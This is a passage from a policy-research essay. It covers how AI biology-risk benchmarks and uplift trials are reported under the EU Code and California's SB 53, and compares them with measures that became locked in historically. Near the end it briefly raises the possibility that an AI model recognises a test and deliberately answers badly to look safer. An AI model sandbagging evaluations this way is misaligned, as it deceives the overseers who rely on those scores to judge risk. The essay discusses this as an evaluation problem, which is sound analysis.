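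The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different models. The 2025 results are a reason not to treat an exam score as a measure of practical help, but they are a poor guide to how much help a model from late 2026 provides. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected only a small change. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Most of them had been wrong about the first trial, so their predictions are not a substitute for running a second one.

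### From harmless tasks to a harmful outcome

Researchers would need a series of trials with increasingly strong models to check whether practical help rises with exam scores. Medical researchers want this kind of evidence before they trust a proxy for a treatment's effect. Two trials would not be enough, because a straight line fits any two points. The trials would also need the same tasks and similar participants. Hong's trial gives little evidence on whether a higher-scoring model helps more, because participants could switch freely between models. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the results of laboratory, computer and written-plan studies, so the existing trials cannot serve as this series.

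Even a perfect series would validate the score only for harmless laboratory work. Hong's team supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and tested the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Participants also had only 156 hours and could not ask other people for help. Some of these conditions make the trial easier than a real attempt and others make it harder, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

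The choice of participants also matters. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the heart trial's findings to patients with kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from a trial of novices that AI does not help trained biologists. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR considers trials with experts necessary but much harder to run, partly because success is hard to define when the research is new.

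These trials can also miss rare successes, which matters because a single success with a weapon could be catastrophic. Cancer tests with 50 rats per group had the same problem with rare effects. If none of 77 people completed a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.8% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

Doctors in the heart trial could ethically give patients the drugs because they hoped to save lives, and if patients died, they could count the deaths and stop the trial. Nobody can ethically run a similar trial of a biological attack, so the last steps from laboratory skill to harm remain a matter of judgement.

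Parry and colleagues tried to make that judgement explicit. They asked forecasters to imagine a new trial in which the AI group succeeded five times as often as the internet group (25% against 5%). The median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 then roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. But in the original survey, the middle half of the estimates had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the real trial's results and one another's answers. They may have learned something, or they may only have moved towards the group.

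## Reporting rules for AI biology tests

Researchers cannot yet say how an AI model's score on a biology test relates to the risk of an attack, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have not chosen a test for companies to use. The rules in both places require companies to assess the risk and explain how they did it. A company can therefore drop an outdated test without asking for permission, but it can also pick tests that make its model look safe.

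### The EU Code and the state laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. They can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive proof. The Code calls for "state-of-the-art model evaluations" and gives examples of suitable methods, such as question sets, simulations and trials with people, but it names no biology benchmark.

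This wording gives some protection against lock-in. WMDP was arguably state of the art in 2024, but a company that relied on it alone in 2026 would have trouble defending the choice. But the Code does not list qualifying tests, so each company makes the first judgement itself.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with "catastrophic risk". As xAI (2025) quotes the law, this includes the risk of a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a biological weapon, in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This definition describes a harm, so the company has to work out which test results would amount to expert-level assistance.

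Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they identify and control such risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

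A law that holds companies to their own promises makes precise promises risky, because a company that promises less can be accused of fewer violations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project said OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish.

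### Thresholds without numbers

Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These frameworks generally set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at "significant capability uplift" to someone trying to develop and use such a weapon, and the company plans to apply better evaluations "as they mature". Microsoft can so change its tests freely, but an outsider cannot tell which result would count as significant.

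Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. A young industry is likely to score low against the standards of much older ones, but companies could already be more specific. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

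### xAI's benchmark threshold

xAI came closest to writing a benchmark threshold into its framework. The December 2025 version named three biology benchmarks: the VCT, WMDP and BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol without a list of options. But it set no limit on any of these scores. Its only biological threshold was about refusals. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions from an internal set that xAI had developed with SecureBio. A model could have scored 100% on all three benchmarks and still have met this condition.

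The current version, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June. It names no biology benchmark and sets no numerical threshold, stating only that the company "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". The framework does not explain the change. It borrows much of its terminology from the EU Code, so xAI may have adopted the Code's general wording. Removing the number also made it harder to accuse the company of missing its threshold.

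The benchmarks are still in use. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), treats its biology and chemistry tests as "safety-threshold evaluations" under the June framework. It reports 67.4% on the VCT, 90.0% on WMDP biology and 80.7% on LAB-Bench, and concludes that the model is below the framework's thresholds for dual-use knowledge. Readers cannot check this, because the framework does not state the thresholds. The VCT score is about three times the expert virologists' average, but the two are comparable only if SpaceXAI used the same answer format, which the card's VCT entry does not give.

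The old limit of one in 20 would not have settled much either without a fixed set of questions. SpaceXAI has published Grok 4.6's results on three tests of whether it refuses risky biology requests. Two are internal tests from the model card. The third comes from the outside evaluator LatchBio, whose results appear in SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026):

| Test | Requests | Share not refused |
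|---|---|---|
| Autointent-Bio | Dangerous biology questions | 0.0% |
| BioUseBench, most severe questions | Harmless in intent, but useful for weapons work | 9.3% |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 46 hazardous tasks disguised as ordinary research | 40.8% |

The model would meet a 5% limit on the first test but not on the other two. The tests differ in difficulty, and SpaceXAI generally switched off its production safeguards for the group of tests that includes BioUseBench, so the figures do not contradict one another. But a company that can choose its test can largely determine whether it passes. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research institute GovAI in June 2026, similarly found that the industry has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

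### The STREAM reporting standard

A company can choose its own test and still describe it well enough for others to judge the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a voluntary checklist for this purpose. STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and specifies what a report should disclose about a test, whichever test the company uses. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

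- the threat that the test relates to, the results that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question
- the number and type of questions, and how the company graded the answers
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts and tools it had
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how people did on the same test and who they were, or another point of comparison
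- what the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long it had to interpret the results before release

Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For example, a test graded by people needs different details from one graded by a program.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the checklist, which they had all helped to write, to assess the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met by at least one report for at least one test, eight of them fully and eight in part. The counts for individual tests were lower. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its version of ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19 for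 any test.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They did not include sample questions, fully describe how the company had prompted the model, or specify which results would have led to a different conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but did not state how it would combine them to reach a conclusion about the model.

All three companies used a form of the VCT, but even here a reader would have had trouble comparing them:

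| Report | VCT answer format | Confidence intervals | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | One correct answer | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Several correct answers | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One correct answer | Yes | No |

The answer format changed how two OpenAI models compared. With one correct answer per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested them in its recommended format, with several correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had published its report before SecureBio recommended that format, so it had not concealed anything. But readers who saw only the 59% scores would have missed a clear improvement in the model's knowledge of virology.

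The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they disclosed without being asked. The sample is also small, and Reed and colleagues chose the three reports because they were unusually detailed. The researchers have the impression that reports have generally become more detailed over time.

STREAM would make it easier to replace a test, because a company that switched to a new one would have to explain what the new test measures and what its scores mean. But STREAM would not make scores on different tests comparable. If two companies follow every criterion but use different tests, a reader will understand both results and still not know which model is more dangerous.

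### A standard format for uplift

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) found that existing requirements give companies "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats, which makes their results hard to compare. Evaluations also focus mostly on the public version of a model and less on *trusted access* programmes, in which a company gives selected users capabilities that it withholds from others.

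One of GovAI's nine recommendations is that companies report biological uplift in a standard format. Published trial results suggest why this would help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored 5.1% on the VCT without AI and 27.7% with it. A company could correctly report that as a gain of 22.6 percentage points, as scores 5.4 times as high, or as odds 7.1 times as high. A regulator who compared one company's odds with another's percentage points could not tell which had found more uplift. A standard format would also have to cover who took part, what the comparison group could use and which safeguards were on, since these can change the result more than the choice of measure does.

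A common reporting format constrains companies less than a common test would, because they could replace every task in a trial and still report its result in the same way. GovAI notes that some of its recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code, so for now companies can ignore the format.

### Comparison against flexibility

Regulators have good reasons to want a common test as well. If five companies' models are equally safe and chance decides which comes first on each of six tests, each model has a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of coming first at least once. Most of the companies could then truthfully advertise a first place.

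SpaceXAI's recent announcements show how selective reporting could mislead, though they are not a clear case of it. In September 2026 the company publicised LatchBio's refusal test, on which Grok 4.6 came first. Three weeks later, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reported only one biology result, another first place, with a score of 62.4%. That score combines refusing hazardous tasks with completing routine ones, so readers could not tell from the announcement how many hazardous tasks the model had attempted. However, LatchBio is an outside evaluator, and SpaceXAI had published the two parts of the score separately for Grok 4.6, along with a second LatchBio test on which that model did worse than Anthropic's Opus 5.

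A compulsory test would stop companies from choosing their own tests, but lawmakers would find it hard to remove. If California had written the VCT into its law in 2025, companies would have to keep reporting a score that can no longer rule out danger until the legislature acted. Other governments might have copied the requirement by then. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Chemical regulators had the same difficulty removing Guideline 401, which had spread to every OECD country through mutual acceptance of data.

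The AI Office may be able to compare models without such a rule. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the Office as part of a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI, after an earlier contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the Office ran the same tests on every company's models, it could compare the models and still leave companies free to use other tests. But companies would have good reason to run the Office's tests themselves first, so those tests could still become a default. The group also includes GovAI and SaferAI, the organisation behind Stelling and colleagues' review of company frameworks. So some of the main critics of current reporting are helping to build a possible alternative, which gives them useful expertise but also an interest in its success.

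### Provisions for replacing a test

A rule that requires a common test could also make it easier to replace, for instance by setting a date by which someone must decide whether to keep it. Current rules provide for reviews only of broader documents. California's law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to justify material changes publicly, and the AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of codes of practice. xAI has promised a full risk assessment every year and regular checks on whether its benchmarks are adequate. None of these sets a review date for a particular test, and under all of them an old test continues if the reviewers do nothing. A stricter rule, which neither the EU Code nor California's law contains, would have a test lapse after a year or two unless someone made the case for renewing it.

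Retirement criteria would state in advance which results make a test unsuitable, but a poor criterion could remove a useful test. A rule that withdrew any biology exam on which a model beat the experts would have removed the VCT as soon as SecureBio published it, because o1 already outscored the experts, even though the exam could still show that o3 was better than o1. A rule that waited for saturation would have kept the VCT long after it stopped being able to rule out danger. The criteria would therefore have to specify which use of a test they end, so that a company could stop treating the VCT as evidence of safety but continue to compare models with it. Neither the Code nor California's law has such criteria. Companies that follow STREAM report which results would rule a capability in or out, but they do not have to drop a test that can no longer do so.

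When companies switch tests, they could report results from both the old and new ones for a fixed period, so that readers can tell whether a lower score came from a safer model or a harder exam. SecureBio did this when it published GPT-6.2 Astra's results on both versions of the VCT, but neither the Code nor California's law requires it. The extra cost is trivial for an exam. Running two laboratory trials in full would rarely be practical, but a new trial could repeat one or two tasks from the previous one.

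Someone also needs the authority to withdraw a test. The OECD could delete Guideline 401 because it had adopted the guideline, whereas OpenAI could only ask other developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified. SecureBio could stop licensing the VCT, but it would be giving up its own product. The AI Office can issue guidance, but the Code approves no particular biology tests, so the Office has none to withdraw. If the Office adopted the tests it has commissioned, it would have tests to withdraw. The conditions for retiring them would be easier to set at the time of adoption, before companies have years of results to protect.

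## What kept these measures in place and what removed them

Years of past results, rules, reviewers' expectations and a lack of accepted substitutes all helped keep the six older measures in place. The years in the table run from the best-known early criticism of a measure to when it stopped being the default for at least some users.

| Measure | Who controlled the default | Did a rule require it? | Years from criticism to loss of default status | Replacement | Immediate cause of change | What survived |
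|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Authors and reviewers | No | 19 by 2025, and the loss is only partial | COMET | Gradual adoption by authors, for unclear reasons | BLEU in most translation papers |
| ImageNet accuracy | Authors and reviewers | No | About 3 (2019–2022), but not for image classifiers | Tests of models that handle images and text | Change of task | Top-1 accuracy for image classifiers, and the FID |
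| Exam benchmarks (MMLU) | A few developers and testing companies | No | About 2 (2024–2026) | Harder exams and longer tasks | Scores stopped rising | The exam format |
| LD50 test | OECD and national regulators | Yes | 21 (1981–2002) | Three tests that use fewer animals | Deletion by the OECD | The LD50 as a unit |
| Draize test | OECD and national regulators | Yes | 45 in the EU (1971–2016) | Combinations of cell and tissue tests | Animal-welfare laws and accepted alternatives | The guideline, and rabbit results as the standard |
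| Two-year rat study | ICH and national regulators | Yes | Over 40 (1970s–2022), for some drugs | Weight-of-evidence assessment | Prospective trial | The study itself, for uncertain drugs and for pesticides |

Several of these dates are judgements. Papers on image classifiers still report ImageNet accuracy, so the table uses the year when researchers' overall use of ImageNet peaked, which was 2022 according to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026). The end date for MMLU is 2026 because the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer reported a score on it by then, as noted in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

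The delays in toxicology look shorter when counted from the first accepted substitute. By that count, the LD50 test lasted ten years (from 1992) instead of 21, and the Draize test seven (from 2009) instead of 45. Drug regulators relaxed the requirement for the rat study and accepted its substitute in the same guideline. Toxicologists therefore spent much of the time waiting for a substitute that regulators would accept. But acceptance depended on the regulators as well as the science, since a method for estimating a lethal dose with about six animals was published in 1943.

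### Criticism and substitutes

Criticism alone was not enough to displace a measure. Translation researchers relied more on BLEU even as the evidence against it grew. Akhtar and colleagues found a similar pattern in 60 language-model benchmarks, chosen mainly because developers were actively using them. Forty had documented problems, such as wrong answers or test questions that had leaked into training data. Criticism was also not always necessary, since ImageNet's annual contest ended two years before Recht and colleagues published their second test set.

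These measures may have stayed in place partly because authors often do not state what a score is supposed to show. Yang and colleagues had two people annotate 50 papers on text generation, and the annotators judged that the papers named the quality a metric measured in only 21% to 36% of cases. An author who has claimed only a higher BLEU score has nothing to retract if a critic shows that BLEU is a poor measure of accuracy.

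Having a substitute available was not enough to remove a measure either. Translation researchers could use chrF for free, vision researchers had corrected ImageNet labels, and companies had the fixed dose procedure for a decade before the OECD deleted the LD50 test. The same happened in image captioning, which is not one of the six cases. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) found 71 automatic metrics in 314 papers, but five, including BLEU, had dominated since 2015. Four of the five compare wording rather than meaning. Use of other metrics has grown only in recent years.

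Captioning researchers also reported four or five metrics per paper. In the worked example, reporting both the old and new measures let users drop the old one without losing comparability, but the captioning papers suggest that dropping a measure can take many years. Reporting several scores also gives little protection if most of them share the same weakness.

Removing a measure usually required a substitute, but there were exceptions. The EU's cosmetics ban ended animal tests of ingredients in 2009 although no alternative covered the Draize test's full range. Lawmakers can remove a measure without a full replacement if they accept the gap. ImageNet accuracy also lost its central place without a better measure of classification, because researchers had moved on to other tasks.

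### Authority and incentives

Where a rule required the measure, companies could not abandon it until the authority behind the rule acted. OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) shows how deletion turned the LD50 test from a safe choice for companies into a risky one. Regulators would still accept an LD50 study begun before the deletion date. A study begun later would not be covered by mutual acceptance, and the company might have to repeat it with one of the three alternative tests.

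The OECD gave laboratories a year to learn the new methods. According to its *Replaced and cancelled test guidelines*, it has since allowed 18 months between deciding to delete a test and deleting it, so that countries can update regulations that refer to the test. Machine learning has no equivalent procedure. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had no standard way to withdraw a dataset.

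Authorities can also spread a new method that scientists are slow to adopt. *Lessons for the Future of NAMs from History, Philosophy and Social Studies*, a paper on non-animal testing, gives an example from the mid-20th century. The scientific case for using laboratory-bred animals was clear, but many researchers kept buying from farm and pet breeders, partly because laboratory-bred animals cost more. National and international bodies helped change this by issuing guidelines that required laboratory-bred animals.

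But an authority may not use its power to change a test. ICH could have dropped the mouse cancer study in the 1990s, but its members decided against it. General commitments have also had limited effect. EU law has long treated animal testing as a last resort, yet laboratories used more than 15 million animals for regulatory tests between 2015 and 2023, according to *Critical appraisal of the european commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing*. In June 2026, the European Commission published a plan to phase out these tests in chemical safety, after a citizens' initiative pressed for one.

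Without any authority requiring it, the exam benchmarks changed fastest, because developers with nearly perfect scores had no more progress to report. This explanation applies only to scores with a fixed maximum. Image generators already score better than real photographs on the FID, where lower is better, but researchers can keep reporting improvements because the score can still fall.

The prospective trial was decisive for the rat study, but no other measure in the table needed one. Regulators replaced the LD50 test, for example, after ordinary validation studies. A trial seems most useful when people disagree about whether a test adds anything and cannot settle the question by observing the real outcome.

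In five of the six cases, the people who changed the measure gained something besides better evidence. AI developers could show progress again, vision researchers could measure what their new models did, and drug companies could save the cost of a two-year study. Regulators and cosmetics companies were under pressure from campaigners and animal-welfare laws. BLEU is the exception, because authors began to stop using it without a new rule, a ceiling on scores or a change of task. Criticism may have worked in that case, very slowly, once free software made COMET easy to use.

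A separate incentive to switch is therefore the best candidate for a general condition for replacing a measure, but six cases cannot establish it. The other explanations are also hard to separate using these cases, because the three toxicology tests all had a rule behind them, an authority that could change it, a campaign against them and an alternative that was expensive to validate, while the three machine-learning measures had none of these. Any of the four could explain why one group lasted longer than the other.

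### The procedure and the number

Regulators removed the conventional LD50 test but kept the LD50 as a measure. ICCVAM, a US government committee, reviewed the revised up-and-down procedure in 2000 and 2001 and recommended it as a replacement for the conventional test. Its *Overview and Recommendations* describes the procedure's purpose as estimating the LD50 needed for classification and labelling. The new procedure did not address the objection that the LD50 is a weak guide to human poisoning.

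Regulators stopped using the Draize test's total score out of 110 but kept testing substances in rabbits' eyes. The change mattered because the total had been a poor target for alternative tests. *Cosmetics Europe compilation of historical serious eye damage/eye irritation in vivo data* explains that validation studies in the 1990s often compared new methods with a version of this score that ignored whether an injury healed. Later studies used the regulatory classes, which take healing into account.

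These two changes solve different problems. A new procedure can fix a test that is cruel, expensive or insecure, even if it produces the same number. But it will still produce poor evidence if that number does not support the conclusions people draw from it. The revised answer keys for MMLU, for example, improved only the procedure.

### Benefits of keeping an old measure

Tracking a trend requires keeping the same measure rather than repeatedly replacing it. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time. The rest, however well designed, have too few results to show much about progress.

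A measure whose scores have stopped improving may also become useful again. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 benchmark score histories by shape. In 378, the best score soon levelled off, but in another 241 it stayed almost flat for a long time and then rose sharply. A field that retired every benchmark at the first plateau would have missed some of those rises.

Regulators value familiarity for a different reason. *Testing Chemical Safety* reports that they tend to see traditional tests as less "risky" and have long experience interpreting the results. For *Chemicals regulation and non-animal methods*, Carusi (2024) surveyed 146 people involved in chemical safety, interviewed 19 and held five focus groups. Participants disagreed about what it takes to validate a new test, and Carusi concludes that validation is partly a matter of trust. One government expert said toxicologists become uneasy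 about dismissing an effect they have seen in an animal, even if it is not statistically significant.

Some campaigners defend animal data on similar grounds, though others want to end animal studies altogether. Carusi cites a Pesticide Action Network report warning that companies could use theories about how a chemical works to argue away harm found in animal studies. A fixed test has a real advantage because a company cannot easily swap it for one with a more convenient result.

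Familiarity with a measure is less useful if only specialists know its faults. Marie and colleagues took one system's Japanese–English translations and replaced the last sentence with a single word repeated 10,000 times. The BLEU score for the whole set fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a gap that most authors would consider enormous. The difference was not statistically significant, but most authors had stopped running significance tests.

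The best argument for replacing measures slowly is that new methods often do worse than their first results suggest. COMET-22 fell behind BLEU in 2025 on difficult texts, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within months. The replacement for the rat study had a similar problem. Bourcier and colleagues cite an analysis of 289 existing medicines in which knowledge of a drug's action and its early tissue effects identified 98% of those that caused tumours in rats. In the prospective trial, only four of the 12 drugs expected to cause tumours in rats clearly did so. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the gap is large enough to justify testing a replacement on new cases before dropping the old measure.

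### How typical are these cases?

The six measures are famous because they lasted and people argued about them. Hardly anyone would write the history of a measure that its field dropped soon after the first criticism, so these cases can show how lock-in happens but not how often it happens.

Ott and colleagues' data suggest that most benchmarks never become established enough to be locked in. But the most popular 10% of language datasets were used in as many papers as all the others combined, and in computer vision the same was true of the top 5%. Lock-in could therefore be rare among measures and still affect a large share of research. The data come from a public website with incomplete records, and they do not show whether users knew a benchmark's faults or had a better option.

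In *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, Blind (2007) analyses a large database of formal standards, which avoids the bias towards famous cases. Faster technological change shortened the standards' lifetimes, which fits the contrast between exam benchmarks, which last a few years, and toxicology tests, which last for decades. But a standard's lifetime does not show whether people should have replaced it sooner.

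Marie and colleagues' count of new translation metrics gives a rough, very low success rate for challengers in one field. This rate may overstate the field's resistance to change, because 79 of the 108 metrics came from the WMT metrics task, and their creators may have cared more about the competition than about persuading other researchers to switch.

None of these studies measures lock-in directly. A study that did would have to list measures, including obscure ones, when each first drew serious criticism, record whether a better alternative existed, and follow them all for years.

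### Where AI biosecurity differs

Critics of the older measures could usually inspect them. Researchers could find the wrong answers in MMLU and the shortcuts in WMDP because both exams were public. Developers have good reason to keep more dangerous questions secret, but secrecy also hides such flaws. Rat studies are often confidential too, although regulators at least receive the full results.

Unlike a rat, an AI model might recognise that it is being tested and answer badly on purpose, which would make it look safer than it is. Repeating the exam would correct for random noise but not for this error, and a second exam might have the same problem. The check based on item response theory can catch some, but not all, of these deliberate wrong answers.

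AI tests also measure something that changes much faster. A chemical is as poisonous today as it was in 1985, so regulators can still use old LD50 results, but an exam score describes one model, which its developer may replace within months. The ICH trial took more than seven years from its first call for predictions to its closing date. A trial of AI models that took as long would end with results for models that few people still used. On the other hand, companies have less to lose by abandoning a test when their old scores will soon be irrelevant.

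Only a few companies publish biological test results. They could agree on a new test far more quickly than thousands of translation researchers, but they also have a commercial interest in the outcome. According to the study of Indian models, a developer may leave out a benchmark for strategic reasons or to save money, as well as because it is saturated. When so few companies report, one omission can remove much of the evidence. Pesticide companies also have an interest in their results, but the regulator decides which tests they must run.

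Finally, there are no real outcomes to check biosecurity scores against. A critic can therefore show that a test contains errors or has become too easy, but not that another test predicts attacks better. Since a measure is locked in only if a better alternative exists, lock-in would be very hard to prove for these tests, even if it had already happened.
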